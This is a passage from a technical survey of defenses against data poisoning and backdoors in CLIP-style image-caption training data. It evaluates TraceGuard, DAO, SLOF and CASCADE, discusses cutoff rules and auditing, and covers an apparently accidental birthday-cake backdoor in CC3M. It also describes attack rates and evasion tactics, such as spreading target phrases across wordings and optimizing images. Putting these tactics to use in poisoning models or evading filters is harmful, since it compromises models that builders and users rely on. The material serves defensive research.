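TraceGuard embeds the corpus with OpenAI's frozen CLIP ViT-B/32 and finds the 10 nearest images and, separately, the 10 nearest captions for each pair. It searches the whole corpus and not a random batch, although for corpora above 30,000 pairs the search is approximate. Write $e^x_i$ and $e^y_i$ for the image and caption embeddings of pair $i$, scaled to length 1, and $N_x(i)$ and $N_y(i)$ for its $k$ nearest neighbors by image and by caption. Neighbor Support supplies two of the six features, one in each direction:

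$$S_{x\to y}(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_x(i)}\langle e^y_i,e^y_j\rangle,\qquad S_{y\to x}(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_y(i)}\langle e^x_i,e^x_j\rangle$$

$S_{x\to y}$ is low if images similar to the pair's image have captions unlike its caption, and $S_{y\to x}$ is low if captions similar to its caption have images unlike its image.

Neighbor Disagreement compares two short walks through the corpus. One goes from the pair to an image neighbor and then to a caption neighbor of that neighbor. The other takes the caption step first. If the matrices $P_x$ and $P_y$ hold the probabilities of each step, the feature is the length of the difference between the two resulting distributions:

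$$D(i)=\big\lVert (P_xP_y)_{i}-(P_yP_x)_{i}\big\rVert_2$$

The subscript $i$ picks out the row for pair $i$.

The Image-Text Support Gap measures how much similarity drops between the two spaces. It takes the average image similarity between a pair and its image neighbors, subtracts $S_{x\to y}$, does the same starting from the captions, and keeps the larger result. Text-Span Frequency is the share of the corpus that contains the most common short phrase in the caption. Text-Span Erasure Gain is the largest increase in $S_{x\to y}$ from deleting any one phrase from the caption.

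For example, with $k=2$, the patched photograph of a dog with the caption "a photo of a banana" has two of three clean dog pairs as its image neighbors and two of three clean banana pairs as its caption neighbors. Each clean pair has the other two of its kind as neighbors in both spaces. Suppose that two images or two captions have a similarity of 0.8 if they are about the same thing and 0.3 otherwise, and that deleting "banana" from the false caption raises its similarity to the dog captions from 0.3 to 0.5.

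| Feature | Clean dog pair | Patched dog with banana caption |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor Support, image to caption | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Neighbor Support, caption to image | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Neighbor Disagreement | 0 | 0.87 |
| Image-Text Support Gap | 0 | 0.5 |
| Text-Span Erasure Gain | 0 | 0.2 |

To get the 0.87, follow the two walks. The one that starts with an image step ends at the three dog pairs with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The one that starts with a caption step ends at the three banana pairs with the same probabilities. The length of the difference is

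$$\sqrt{2\left(\tfrac{1}{16}+\tfrac{1}{16}+\tfrac{1}{4}\right)}\approx 0.87$$

In a real attack, many of a poisoned pair's caption neighbors would come from other poisoned pairs. The pair can still be detectable, because those captions belong to photographs of many different things, so caption-to-image support stays low. The crowding that makes SLOF and DAO fail is therefore less of a problem here.

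If the encoder has learned the trigger, it could place all the patched photographs close together. Each poisoned pair would then have other poisoned pairs as neighbors in both spaces, and the group would look as consistent as a set of real banana photographs. Comparing neighborhoods would therefore need an encoder that has never seen the poison, while DAO has worked best with one trained on it. This follows from the formulas, but nobody appears to have tested it. Zhang and colleagues found that training on the suspect data helps against random errors, which share no trigger for the encoder to learn. On chest X-rays with swapped reports, LEMoN's AUC rose from 66.3% with a public medical encoder to 77.0% with one trained on the noisy data.

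### From rankings to a removal set

The filter then chooses which pairs to remove, without an estimate of the poisoning rate:

1. Rank all pairs by each feature and convert the positions to percentiles, with the most suspicious pairs at the top.
2. Combine the percentiles into five rankings. One uses the geometric mean of the two Neighbor Support percentiles and one uses Neighbor Disagreement alone. Two take the higher percentile of Erasure Gain and either Frequency or the Support Gap. The last takes the highest of all six.
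3. Count, for each pair, how many of the five rankings place it in their top 10%.
4. Choose as the base ranking the one whose top pairs have the highest counts. If it relies on phrases, they must recur near the top but be uncommon in the corpus as a whole.
5. Cut the base ranking at one of eleven fixed fractions between 1% and 70% to get an initial set.
6. Build alternative sets from shared phrases or from sharp drops in the feature values.
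7. Remove the alternative whose pairs have the highest counts relative to the rest of the corpus, or the initial set if no alternative qualifies.

For the cut, let $c(p)$ be the average count in the top fraction $p$ minus the average count outside it. Among the fractions where $c(p)$ is at least 1, the filter picks the one that maximizes

$$p\,\big(c(p)-2\big)$$

Each of the five rankings has a tenth of the pairs in its top 10%, so the average count over all pairs is 0.5. Suppose the top 5% of pairs have an average count of 4. The remaining 95% then average about 0.32, so $c$ is 3.68 and the formula gives 0.084. If expanding the set to 10% lowers its average count to 3, $c$ is 2.78 and the formula gives only 0.078, so the filter stays with the 5% cutoff.

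The smallest possible initial set is 1% of the corpus. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, that set contains at least 99 clean pairs for each poisoned one, and only step 6 can improve that ratio. In step 6, the filter searches for a phrase that appears in enough of the initial set but is rare elsewhere, then collects every pair that contains it, including pairs far down the ranking. If no single phrase appears in enough of the set, it combines several. If it finds no suitable phrases, it checks whether the raw value of a feature drops sharply after a small group at the top, and selects that group if so. It never merges sets built in different ways.

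### Results on 19 attacks

Li and colleagues tested the filter on 19 attacks with the same settings. On average it removed 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean pairs, and it removed at least 90% of the poison in every attack. The next best filter, VDC, removed an average of 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean pairs.

Only seven of the attacks poison image-caption data for contrastive pretraining. Nine concern fine-tuning of models that write text about images, one concerns retrieval, and two poison image-only data, to which the researchers added class names as captions. For the seven pretraining attacks, each cell below gives recall and then FPR, in percent.

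| Attack | CLIPScore filtering | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.4 / 4.6 | 100 / 4.5 |
| Targeted poisoning | 100 / 4.8 | 100 / 4.8 |
| MM-Poison | 99.7 / 4.7 | 99.5 / 4.7 |
| BadCLIP | 97.7 / 3.6 | 99.2 / 3.6 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7 / 4.1 | 91.3 / 4.1 |
| C² Attack | 1.1 / 5.1 | 99.6 / 4.0 |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3 / 4.9 | 100 / 4.7 |

CLIPScore filtering does about as well as TraceGuard on five of the seven, with far less work, but TraceGuard is much better on C² Attack and BadCLIP++. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) inserts a phrase about the target into the original caption, so the text still partly describes the picture and image-caption similarity is less useful. The 19 attacks do not include the clean-label patch, on which the outlier scores did worst.

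After training on the filtered data, the attack metric (usually the attack success rate) was at most 1% in 13 cases and at most 10% in 17. It stayed at 39.2% for TokenSwap, a fine-tuning attack, and at about 94% for ToxicTextCLIP.

The improvement depends on which pairs are removed, not simply on training with less data. In three training runs on BadCLIP++, the backdoor worked 88.7% of the time on average without filtering and 88.8% after Li and colleagues removed random pairs. Removing the same number of pairs with TraceGuard cut the rate to 4.2%, about as low as the 5.6% they got by removing exactly the poisoned pairs. Choosing which pairs to remove by similarity and density left the rate at 87.9%.

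### Which parts matter

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method and retrained the model each time. The table gives the ASR, in percent, for BadCLIP++ and for Text-Guided Backdoor, the retrieval attack.

| Version of the filter | BadCLIP++ | Text-Guided Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 91.4 | 31.1 |
| Complete method | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Fixed removal of 5% | 84.6 | 58.9 |
| Average of the six rankings | 90.0 | 23.9 |
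| Without Neighbor Support | 88.8 | 34.3 |
| Without Neighbor Disagreement and Support Gap | 88.2 | 79.6 |
| Without the two phrase features | 89.2 | 49.6 |
| Without the search for sharp drops | 88.4 | 1.1 |

Each figure comes from one training run, and the results for Text-Guided Backdoor vary a lot between runs, so only the large differences in its column mean much. The BadCLIP++ results are clearer, since taking away any one part of the method restores almost the whole backdoor. The complete method and the fixed cut both remove 5% of this corpus, so the complete method does better because it chooses different pairs.

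The steps after the initial cut find much of the poison. The initial set contained 58% of the BadCLIP++ poison, and the final set contained all of it. On MP-Nav, a fine-tuning attack, recall rose from 5% to 100% and the FPR fell from 20.1% to 4.4%. Extending the cut further down the same ranking could not have lowered the FPR, so the later steps must have replaced most of the initial set.

The evidence on whether the features measure training influence is mixed. Li and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each pair reinforces the attack, then compared these estimates with the features. The rank correlation reached 0.76 for Neighbor Support on BadCLIP and 0.67 for Neighbor Disagreement on BadCLIP++. On Text-Guided Backdoor, no feature's correlation exceeded 0.26, yet the filter nearly eliminated that attack.

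In another experiment, they weakened five attacks without changing the poisoning rate, and the poisoned pairs became harder to tell from clean ones. This fits the theory. But they weakened four of the attacks by loosening the link between source and target in each poisoned pair, which would shrink several of the features directly, regardless of how the pairs affected training.

### Failures at low poisoning rates

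TraceGuard missed all the BadCLIP++ poison at the four nonzero rates tested below 5%, which is the most worrying result for web-scale data. It removed 10% of the corpus at each of these rates, and removing that many pairs at random would have caught about a tenth of the poison. At a rate of 20%, TraceGuard removed all the poison and cut the ASR from 99.2% to 4.0%.

This is hard to reconcile with the main experiment. There the filter removed 5% of the corpus, including all the poison and 4.72% of the clean pairs, so the poisoning rate $\epsilon$ must satisfy

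$$\epsilon+0.0472\,(1-\epsilon)=0.05\quad\text{so that}\quad\epsilon\approx 0.003$$

That is about 0.3%, which is the rate Liang and colleagues report for their attack and is far below 5%. With the same settings, the filter therefore caught everything in one experiment and nothing in the other.

Li and colleagues conclude that the current rules can miss small poison sets, but this does not explain the success at 0.3%. The second experiment used new samples of clean and poisoned pairs, so the composition of the corpus may matter more than the poisoning rate. The ablations make a collapse of the method plausible, since it works against this attack only if every part works. Nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply yet.

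The filter also had problems at higher poisoning rates. Its recall on Concept-Guided Backdoor fell from 100% at a 10% poisoning rate to 3.4% at 20%. On TokenSwap at 25%, it caught all the poison but also removed a third of the clean pairs.

Even the successful pretraining tests used far more poison than an attacker needs. The main BadCLIP++ run used 0.3% poison, thirty times the 0.01% that Carlini and Terzis used to plant a working patch backdoor.

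### Attackers who know the method

An attacker can also spread the target phrase over several wordings, which takes little effort. For BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, recall stayed at 100% with up to eight wordings. For Text-Guided Backdoor, two wordings reduced recall from 100% to 12.7% and raised the ASR after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. The extra wording does not seem to have weakened the attack, since without a defense it succeeded 33.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the original, though the runs varied widely.

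When Li and colleagues also optimized the images and used four wordings, recall on BadCLIP++ fell to 1%, but the attack's success rate without any defense also fell, from 87.4% to 8.1%. The theory predicts this if hiding the shared pattern weakens the attack, but the result for Text-Guided Backdoor shows that an attacker can sometimes hide the pattern without weakening the attack.

### Several attacks in one corpus

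The filter removes only one set of pairs and never merges alternative sets, so it can miss a second attack. Li and colleagues mixed 600 poisoned pairs from two or four attacks into corpora of 100,000 pairs. When the mixture combined the patch attack and BadCLIP++, the filter caught all of the BadCLIP++ poison but only 4.7% of the patched pairs. In two mixtures of four attacks, it caught less than 1% of the BadCLIP++ poison but at least 90% of the poison from each of the other three attacks. Running the filter again on the remaining pairs might find the attack it missed, but Li and colleagues do not report trying this.

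Changing the public encoder can also let attacks escape, and even where recall stays high, it can make the filter discard many clean pairs. With OpenCLIP, the filter found all the poison on Shadowcast but also discarded half of the clean pairs.

### Using the most obvious poison to find the rest

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, look for repetition more simply. Their detector, CASCADE, predicts a caption embedding from each image, then compares how well the image matches the predicted caption and the real one. It treats the pairs with the largest difference as probable poison. It then measures how close each remaining uncertain caption is, on average, to the captions of those pairs. If the attacker used a few templates about bananas, the other poisoned captions will be close to the ones already found.

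On CC3M, with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, the detector had to flag an average of 5.79% of the clean pairs to find all the poison. Chen and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the share of poisoned pairs that the second stage misses. Their proof requires the reference pairs to be interchangeable with the poison still to be found, which is doubtful because the first stage selects the pairs whose images and captions match worst. The first stage also assumes that poisoned captions don't describe their images, so it couldn't supply poisoned reference pairs if the poison were clean-label.

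## Deciding how much to remove and checking the result

CASCADE had to flag nearly 6% of the clean pairs to find all the poisoned ones, and Chen and colleagues knew when to stop only because they had planted the poisoned pairs themselves. A defender with a real corpus has no labels showing which pairs are poisoned, and must decide from the ranking alone how far down to delete.

The AUC doesn't settle this, because it averages over every possible cutoff. In the tests by Huang and colleagues with ResNet-50, SLOF had a slightly lower AUC on SIG, the periodic pattern, than on the patch (99.69% against 99.86%). Yet to catch 95% of the poison it flagged only 0.04% of the clean pairs for SIG, and 0.25% for the patch. The last 5% of the SIG poison explains the difference. The AUC implies that an average poisoned pair has 0.31% of the clean pairs ranked above it, while the easy 95% have at most 0.04%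 above them. The rest must therefore have at least

$$\frac{0.0031-0.95\times 0.0004}{0.05}\approx 0.054$$

or 5.4% of the clean pairs above them on average. Going after these stragglers costs over a hundred times as many clean pairs as catching all the others.

### Most flagged pairs are clean

Let $\rho$ be the poisoning rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of flagged pairs that are really poisoned is

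$$\frac{r\rho}{r\rho+f(1-\rho)}$$

The table applies this to SLOF's results on the patch attack, per million pairs, at the cutoff where recall is 95%.

| | ResNet-50, 0.01% poison | ViT-B/16, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.25% | 22.9% |
| Poisoned pairs in the corpus | 100 | 1,000 |
| Poisoned pairs flagged | 95 | 950 |
| Clean pairs flagged | about 2,500 | about 229,000 |
| Poisoned share of flagged pairs | 3.7% | 0.4% |

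With ResNet-50, more than 96% of the deleted pairs are clean, but they make up only a quarter of a percent of the corpus, so losing them hardly affects training. With ViT-B/16, the defender loses nearly a quarter of the data, even though the AUC of 96.42% seems high.

The share is so low that the contributor of any one flagged pair is almost certainly innocent. Li and colleagues warn against treating removal as proof that a contributor acted maliciously.

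### Ways to set the cutoff

A defender can delete every pair that scores above a threshold. Huang and colleagues suggest deriving the threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the scores, but they don't test a particular rule. This is difficult with DAO's scores because raising ratios to a power stretches the upper tail, and a few near-duplicates with tiny k-distances can inflate the standard deviation. Taking logarithms first and replacing the mean with the median should give a more stable threshold, though this is a statistical argument and hasn't been tested. A defender shouldn't reuse a threshold from one corpus on another, since the scores depend on the encoder, $k$ and the size of the reference sample.

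At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the poisoned pairs seem unlikely to form a visible bump at the top of the score distribution, separated by a gap where the defender could cut. If the defender removes enough of the pairs with the highest SLOF scores to catch 95% of the patched ones, the removed set contains 26 clean pairs for every patched pair.

Deleting a fixed percentage is simpler, and the defender knows in advance how much data will be lost. Huang and colleagues removed the top 10% in their main experiment. When they varied the percentage, removing 1% was enough to stop the patch attack. They write that 5% is sufficient for other triggers, but this is too optimistic, since two of their backdoors partly survived a 10% cut.

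Removing a fixed percentage of pairs fails if more than that percentage is poisoned. When Li and colleagues poisoned 20% of a corpus with BadCLIP++, removing a fixed 5% left the backdoor working 97.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% for TraceGuard's adaptive cut. But an attacker is unlikely to control a fifth of a web corpus, and at poisoning rates below 5% the adaptive cut missed this poison altogether.

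Knowing the poisoning rate would not help much if the ranking were poor. In a test with TokenSwap at 50% poisoning, Li and colleagues set a simple cutoff rule to the true rate, and it deleted half the corpus but removed only 50.8% of the poisoned pairs, about as many as random deletion would. TraceGuard removed 92.1% of them while deleting the same number of pairs overall.

Removing a fixed percentage of pairs therefore seems the sensible default for outlier scores on a web corpus. The defender can decide how much data can be removed without hurting the final model too much, then plant known poisoned pairs and measure how many the filter catches at that percentage.

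### Attack success after retraining

Huang and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 models from scratch on the 90% of each poisoned CC3M copy with the lowest DAO scores. In a second version, they added a nearest-neighbor self-supervised loss that learns from one kind of data at a time, so that training did not rely only on matching images to captions. They compared both versions with RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, which train on the unfiltered corpus. The table gives the ASR in percent.

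| Attack | No defense | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | DAO filter | DAO filter and extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean-label patch | 95.0 | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nashville color filter | 78.7 | 14.6 | 54.5 | 9.6 | 0.3 |
| WaNet | 83.8 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Blend | 75.9 | 51.4 | 53.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Three triggers, one target | 79.5 | 2.0 | 32.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
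| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7 | 13.9 | 30.9 | 15.0 | 0.2 |
| Targeted poisoning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The filter does at least as well as both training methods on every attack except the one with several targets, where RoCLIP is about a point better. The filter is also the only defense that stops targeted poisoning, but that row covers a single chosen image, so each figure reflects just one success or failure.

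A smaller corpus can't explain the drop for the patch. Deleting a random 10% would have left about 207 of the 230 patched pairs.

The extra loss nearly eliminates the two backdoors that survived filtering. Huang and colleagues don't report a run with this loss on the unfiltered corpus, so its own contribution is unclear. RoCLIP and SafeCLIP also use self-supervised losses, but on their own, the color-filter backdoor still worked 14.6% of the time with RoCLIP and 54.5% with SafeCLIP. This suggests that the extra loss mainly eliminates backdoors that filtering has already weakened.

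### How much poison can stay behind

The AUC sets an upper limit on how many poisoned pairs survived the 10% cut, because each survivor must rank as less suspicious than roughly 10% or more of the clean pairs. The table uses the limit from FPR@95 where it is tighter.

| Attack | Poisoned pairs | Survivors of the cut | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 230 | at most 3 | 0.0% |
| Targeted poisoning | 230 | at most 1 | 0.0% |
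| Nashville color filter | 2,300 | at most about 90 | 9.6% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 2,300 | at most 115 | 15.0% |
| Clean-label patch | 1,600 | about 80 to 470 | 0.0% |

The clean-label row is odd because the backdoor vanished even though DAO missed more than 5% of the poison at a 10% cut, which left at least 80 poisoned pairs in the corpus. The color-filter attack may have had fewer pairs left, yet it still worked on nearly a tenth of the test images. Clean-label attacks need more poison to work, which probably accounts for part of the difference. The remaining clean-label pairs are also those whose embeddings the trigger moved least, so they may teach the model the backdoor poorly. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, and repeated runs could shrink the difference.

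A cutoff at 95% recall would be too lenient for targeted poisoning because it could leave 11 copies of the chosen image, and three can be enough for the attack to succeed. The larger 10% cut removes every copy or all but one.

### What the cut costs in accuracy

Huang and colleagues say that removing 10% of the data does not affect performance, and their zero-shot results mostly support this. Across the eight attacks they list, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell for four and rose for four. For the patch attack, it fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. Average accuracy over seven test datasets also moved in both directions, by about a point at most.

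Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the image encoder's features, show a more consistent loss, though a small one for removing a backdoor. Their ImageNet accuracy fell in all eight cases, by 0.6 to 2.6 points and by about 1.2 on average. For the patch, it fell from 49.2% to 48.3%. The worst case was the attack with three triggers and one target, where average accuracy over the seven datasets fell from 57.3% to 54.2% and accuracy on Food101, a set of food photographs, from 54.4% to 47.1%.

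The experiment did not include a model trained on a random 90% of the corpus, so we can't tell whether the probe results got worse because the model saw less data or because the filter removed unusual images that were useful.

With the extra loss, zero-shot accuracy after filtering was 17.4% to 17.9%, above that of the undefended models. RoCLIP lost the most accuracy, scoring 12.2% to 12.8% on the backdoor attacks in the table, about a quarter below the undefended level. SafeCLIP's weakness in these tests was security, since its accuracy was still 16.7% to 17.6%.

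In the 2026 rerun by Li and colleagues, however, SafeCLIP's clean performance fell by 2.6 to 76.8 points across six tests on pretraining attacks, and by more than 50 points in four of them. Most of these corpora had about 100,000 pairs, and SafeCLIP may need more data than that to separate safe pairs from risky ones reliably.

RoCLIP reduced the success rate of BadCLIP++ by 85.4 points in the rerun and that of ToxicTextCLIP by 92.9 points, but it did nothing against BadCLIP or targeted poisoning.

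A defender can combine these methods with filtering. Huang and colleagues suggest running a robust training method on the filtered corpus, or giving it the removed pairs as its risky subset so that the data isn't wasted. They don't report trying either approach with RoCLIP or SafeCLIP.

### High recall without safety

ToxicTextCLIP shows that a filter can have high recall and still fail to stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poisoned pairs, but the attack worked as well as before. To find out why, Li and colleagues retrained the model after deleting different sets of pairs from the training data.

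| Pairs deleted | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 83.0% |
| TraceGuard's full selection | 91.7% | 81.6% |
| Only the poisoned pairs TraceGuard found | 79.0% | 85.0% |
| All poisoned pairs | 1.6% | 84.7% |
| Random clean pairs | 94.4% | 84.7% |

The 9% of poisoned pairs that survived filtering were enough to sustain the attack. The published recall figures fit a total of 900 poisoned pairs, which would leave 78 in a corpus of about 100,000. That is a rate of 0.08%, well within the range where attacks on CLIP succeed. Removing nine tenths of the poisoned pairs from a heavily poisoned corpus may therefore still leave enough for an attack to work.

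The smaller differences in the table mean little. Each row is one training run, and in their main comparison Li and colleagues measured 93.1% for the same attack with no defense, 12 points higher than in this table. The last row is therefore not good evidence that deleting clean pairs strengthens the attack.

With two other filters, too, a defender could not have predicted the attack's success rate from recall. On this attack, CLIPScore filtering found 93.67% of the poison and VDC found 93.78%, a difference of one pair if there were 900 poisoned pairs. The success rate fell by 46 points after CLIPScore filtering but didn't fall after VDC. Perhaps the 57 pairs that CLIPScore filtering missed were less potent than the 56 that VDC missed, or perhaps training runs on this attack vary a lot.

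Clean accuracy can also mislead, because a fall after filtering isn't always a sign of false positives. For Shadowcast and MP-Nav, which are attacks on fine-tuning, accuracy fell by 14 to 19 points after filtering. But when Li and colleagues deleted only poisoned pairs and kept every clean one, accuracy on Shadowcast still fell from 90.2% to about 70%. Deleting random clean pairs left it at 93.0%. The poisoned pairs had evidently been helping the model on the ordinary task.

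### Filtering a corpus with no poison

A filter that always removes 10% of the data will remove 10% of a clean corpus. An adaptive filter could in principle remove nothing from clean data, but when Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard, which is adaptive, on unpoisoned data, it removed 5% of CC3M, 10% of the MS COCO training set and 5% of the COCO validation set. The amount a filter removes is therefore not evidence of an attack.

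The filter did worse on a mixture of datasets. Li and colleagues combined equal numbers of pairs from CC3M, COCO training, COCO validation and CIRR, an image retrieval dataset, and the filter removed 20% of them. It removed 41.4% of the CC3M pairs, 25.8% of CIRR, 7.1% of COCO training and 5.7% of COCO validation.

TraceGuard removed 5% of CC3M when it filtered that dataset alone and 41% when the corpus also included COCO, probably because it ranks pairs against the rest of the corpus. People wrote COCO's captions specifically to describe the images, so alt-text from the web looks badly matched by comparison. Web corpora mix many sources, so a defender should expect this effect and might do better to rank each source separately. Nobody appears to have tested that, and it would leave fewer pairs to compare within small sources.

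### Which clean pairs get deleted

Filtering removes some unpoisoned pairs that are worth removing anyway. When Huang and colleagues looked through the top-ranked images in unpoisoned CC3M, they found many that showed only a notice that the image was no longer available, still paired with the original caption. They think this is why filtering hardly hurts accuracy. They may be right, but they don't report what share of the top 10% these images make up.

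Filtering could also do harm by removing data about underrepresented groups. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audits CLIPScore filtering, using OpenAI's CLIP, on DataComp CommonPool, a pool of web image-text pairs. The filter was more likely to exclude data relating to LGBTQ+ identity and to non-Western regions, and some already underrepresented groups lost a larger share of their data than overrepresented ones. CLIPScore measures how well a caption fits its image, so these results don't directly apply to density scores.

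For density scores, the evidence is mostly theoretical. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) argues that if a distance measure tends to place members of a group near each other, LOF will report too many outliers from small groups. Minority members have few of their own kind nearby, so their neighborhoods are mixed and looser than the compact neighborhoods of majority members. But if a minority is packed into a small region of the space, LOF can fail to pick out its members. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) likewise finds that changing the distances within a group, or between it and other groups, can raise or lower its LOF scores.

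Scoring in small random batches should make the first problem worse, since most photographs of a rare subject, such as a regional festival, will be the only ones of that subject in their batches. If the pictures around them are densely packed, SLOF and DAO will rank these photographs high for the same reason that they detect poisoned pairs. No published audit seems to have measured this for image-caption data.

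A defender can measure how unevenly the filter removes data, without new training, by comparing the deleted pairs with the whole corpus by language, web domain, place name or subject. Suppose captions in one language make up 2% of the corpus and 6% of the deleted pairs. If the filter removes 10% of the corpus, that language loses 30% of its pairs.

### A procedure for checking the filter

The steps below combine controls that researchers have used with some that rest only on reasoning.

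1. Plant test poison in a copy of the corpus before training the scoring encoder. Use several triggers, each at a realistic rate such as 0.01%, and include true captions as well as false ones. Researchers do this to evaluate detectors, but its use as a routine check on a real corpus is a suggestion from reasoning.
2. Score the copy and set the cutoff by the planted set that is hardest to find. This also rests on reasoning.
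3. Inspect the top-ranked pairs by hand, as Huang and colleagues did with CC3M.
4. Delete the same number of pairs at random from a second copy and train on it with the same settings and random seeds. Li and colleagues used this control.
5. Train on the filtered copy and measure the ASR for every planted trigger, along with clean accuracy. Both teams did this with their own attacks.
6. Delete all the planted pairs, found or not, before training the model for release.

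Planting has to come before encoder training because outlier scores have worked best when the encoder has learned the trigger. Planting 230 pairs per trigger gives a reasonably tight estimate of recall. If the filter finds all 230, its true recall on that kind of poison is at least 98.7%, with 95% confidence.

The chance of finding poison by hand inspection depends on the encoder. In the ResNet-50 example above, a random sample of 100 flagged pairs has a 98% chance of including a poisoned one, compared with 34% for ViT-B/16. The reviewer also has to recognize the poison, which is difficult because a single photograph of a dog with a wrong caption looks like any other web error.

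Counting words should help here, though this too is untested reasoning. If "banana" appears in 0.07% of all captions and the poisoned captions make up 3.7% of the flagged pairs, the word is over fifty times as common among flagged pairs as in the corpus. A defender who ranks words by this ratio would see "banana" near the top and could then look at the images whose captions contain it.

The random control matters because shrinking a corpus can by itself weaken an attack. Across three runs on BadCLIP, Li and colleagues measured an average ASR of 67.2% without filtering and 57.5% after random removal, so a filter that lowered it to 58% would have been no improvement on the control. TraceGuard lowered it to 0.06%, the same rate as deleting exactly the poisoned pairs.

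The ASR test needs enough images and more than one training run. If a trigger fails on all 8 test images, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%. If it fails on all 1,000, the rate is below about 0.3%. Results also vary between runs. In the main comparison by Li and colleagues, TokenSwap still worked 39.2% of the time after filtering, but when they repeated the experiment as a control, it worked 6.3% of the time.

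All this takes much more compute than the filter. Scoring the pairs in CC3M takes one A100 GPU-hour, while each training run takes about 100. Training the scoring encoder, the filtered model and the random control therefore takes about 300 GPU-hours, or 500 if the filtered model and the control are each trained with two seeds. On a larger corpus, a defender may have to run the controls on a sample that includes enough planted pairs for the model to learn the triggers.

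A good result applies only to the kinds of attack that the defender planted. The planted sets should include a trigger word in otherwise ordinary captions as well as visual patches, because tuning the cutoff on patches alone does not show whether it catches attacks like ToxicTextCLIP. To look for triggers they did not plant, the defender can try to recover them from the trained model, starting from suspicious captions.

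## The unplanned backdoor in Conceptual Captions

Some suspicious triggers may come from the web, with no attacker involved. Huang and colleagues trained a CLIP model on their copy of CC3M without adding any poisoned pairs, ranked the pairs by DAO score and inspected the highest-ranked ones. Many had placeholder images that no longer matched their captions. They also found a group of similar birthday-cake pictures that all share one caption, and they suspect these pictures gave the model a backdoor.

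### Placeholder images

Some websites replace a missing picture with an image of a notice that it is no longer available. Huang and colleagues explain that the link still works, so the download program reports no error and saves the notice with the missing picture's caption.

The result resembles targeted poisoning, because the same notice appears with many unrelated captions. Training pulls the notice's embedding toward all of those captions, so it can't end up close to any of them. The notice also looks unlike anything else in a typical batch. This probably explains the high DAO scores, though nobody has measured where these embeddings lie.

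The score should miss the most common placeholders. If one website's notice had replaced more than about 18,000 of the 2.3 million images, each copy's nearest neighbors in a typical batch would all be other copies. Counting identical files would find these easily. The hash check that Carlini and colleagues proposed would also find them, because the notice is a different file from the one the dataset's maintainer saw.

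The experiments with planted poison counted all such pairs as clean. Using ResNet-50 to remove 95% of the patched pairs also removed about 6,400 "clean" ones, some of which were probably notices that a defender would want to remove anyway. The published false positive rates therefore overstate the loss of useful data by an unknown amount.

### The birthday cakes

The shared caption is "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". Huang and colleagues count 798 images with it and put their share of CC3M at about 0.03%. That share fits the 2.3 million pairs they could download (0.035%) better than the full 3.3 million (0.024%).

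At that rate, a cake image shares its batch with 0.7 other cake images on average, and about half are alone in their batch, so crowding doesn't hide them from DAO. Hash checks would not remove them, since they were presumably in the dataset from the start.

The caption's odd grammar suggests how so many pairs came to share it. It reads like a title from a series of stock icons, one for each age, with the number missing. According to Changpinyo and colleagues, CC3M's builders edited the alt-text they collected by replacing names with general words, deleting phrases about time and replacing digits with a # sign. This editing could have made titles ending in "number 30 icon" and "number 40 icon" identical, although the digit rule alone would have left a # behind. If this guess is right, a step meant to make captions easier to learn created hundreds of copies of one caption.

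There are certainly enough copies to matter, since this group is more than twice as large as the 300 pairs Carlini and Terzis used to plant a working backdoor. But their poisoned images showed varied scenes and had only the patch in common, so the model had to learn to respond to the patch and ignore everything else. The cake images resemble one another as whole pictures. None of them shows a cake pasted over a dog, so these pairs don't teach the model to ignore the dog. Repetition alone could teach it to recognize these particular pictures without creating a trigger that works on others.

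### Recovering a trigger

To find out whether the model had learned a trigger, Huang and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for finding backdoors in supervised classifiers. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes a classifier assign any image to a chosen class. A CLIP model has no fixed classes, so the adapted search uses a caption as the target. With $f$ for the image encoder, $g$ for the text encoder, $t$ for the caption and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for a set of ordinary images, the basic form of the objective is

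$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{sim}\big(f(m\odot\Delta+(1-m)\odot x_i),\,g(t)\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The expression inside $f$ is the formula an attacker uses to apply a trigger with pattern $\Delta$ and mask $m$, but here both are unknown. The first term rewards a pattern that moves every image's embedding toward the caption's. The second term sums the mask's values, which penalizes a pattern that covers much of the picture, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without that penalty, the search could replace each photograph with a picture of a cake.

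The test has four steps:

1. Start the pattern from one of the cake images.
2. Adjust the mask and pattern by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights unchanged.
3. Apply the result to the images in ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories.
4. Add the cake caption as a 1,001st category and count how often the model chooses it.

They ran the search on their own CC3M model and on a public OpenCLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder trained on CC12M. For comparison, they also searched for a pattern that would make each model choose "great white shark", an ordinary ImageNet category.

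| Target | Starting pattern | Caption | ASR, CC3M model | ASR, OpenCLIP model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday cake | A cake image | The repeated one from CC3M | 92.38% | 98.92% |
| Great white shark | Random values | A standard template | 45.37% | 13.09% |

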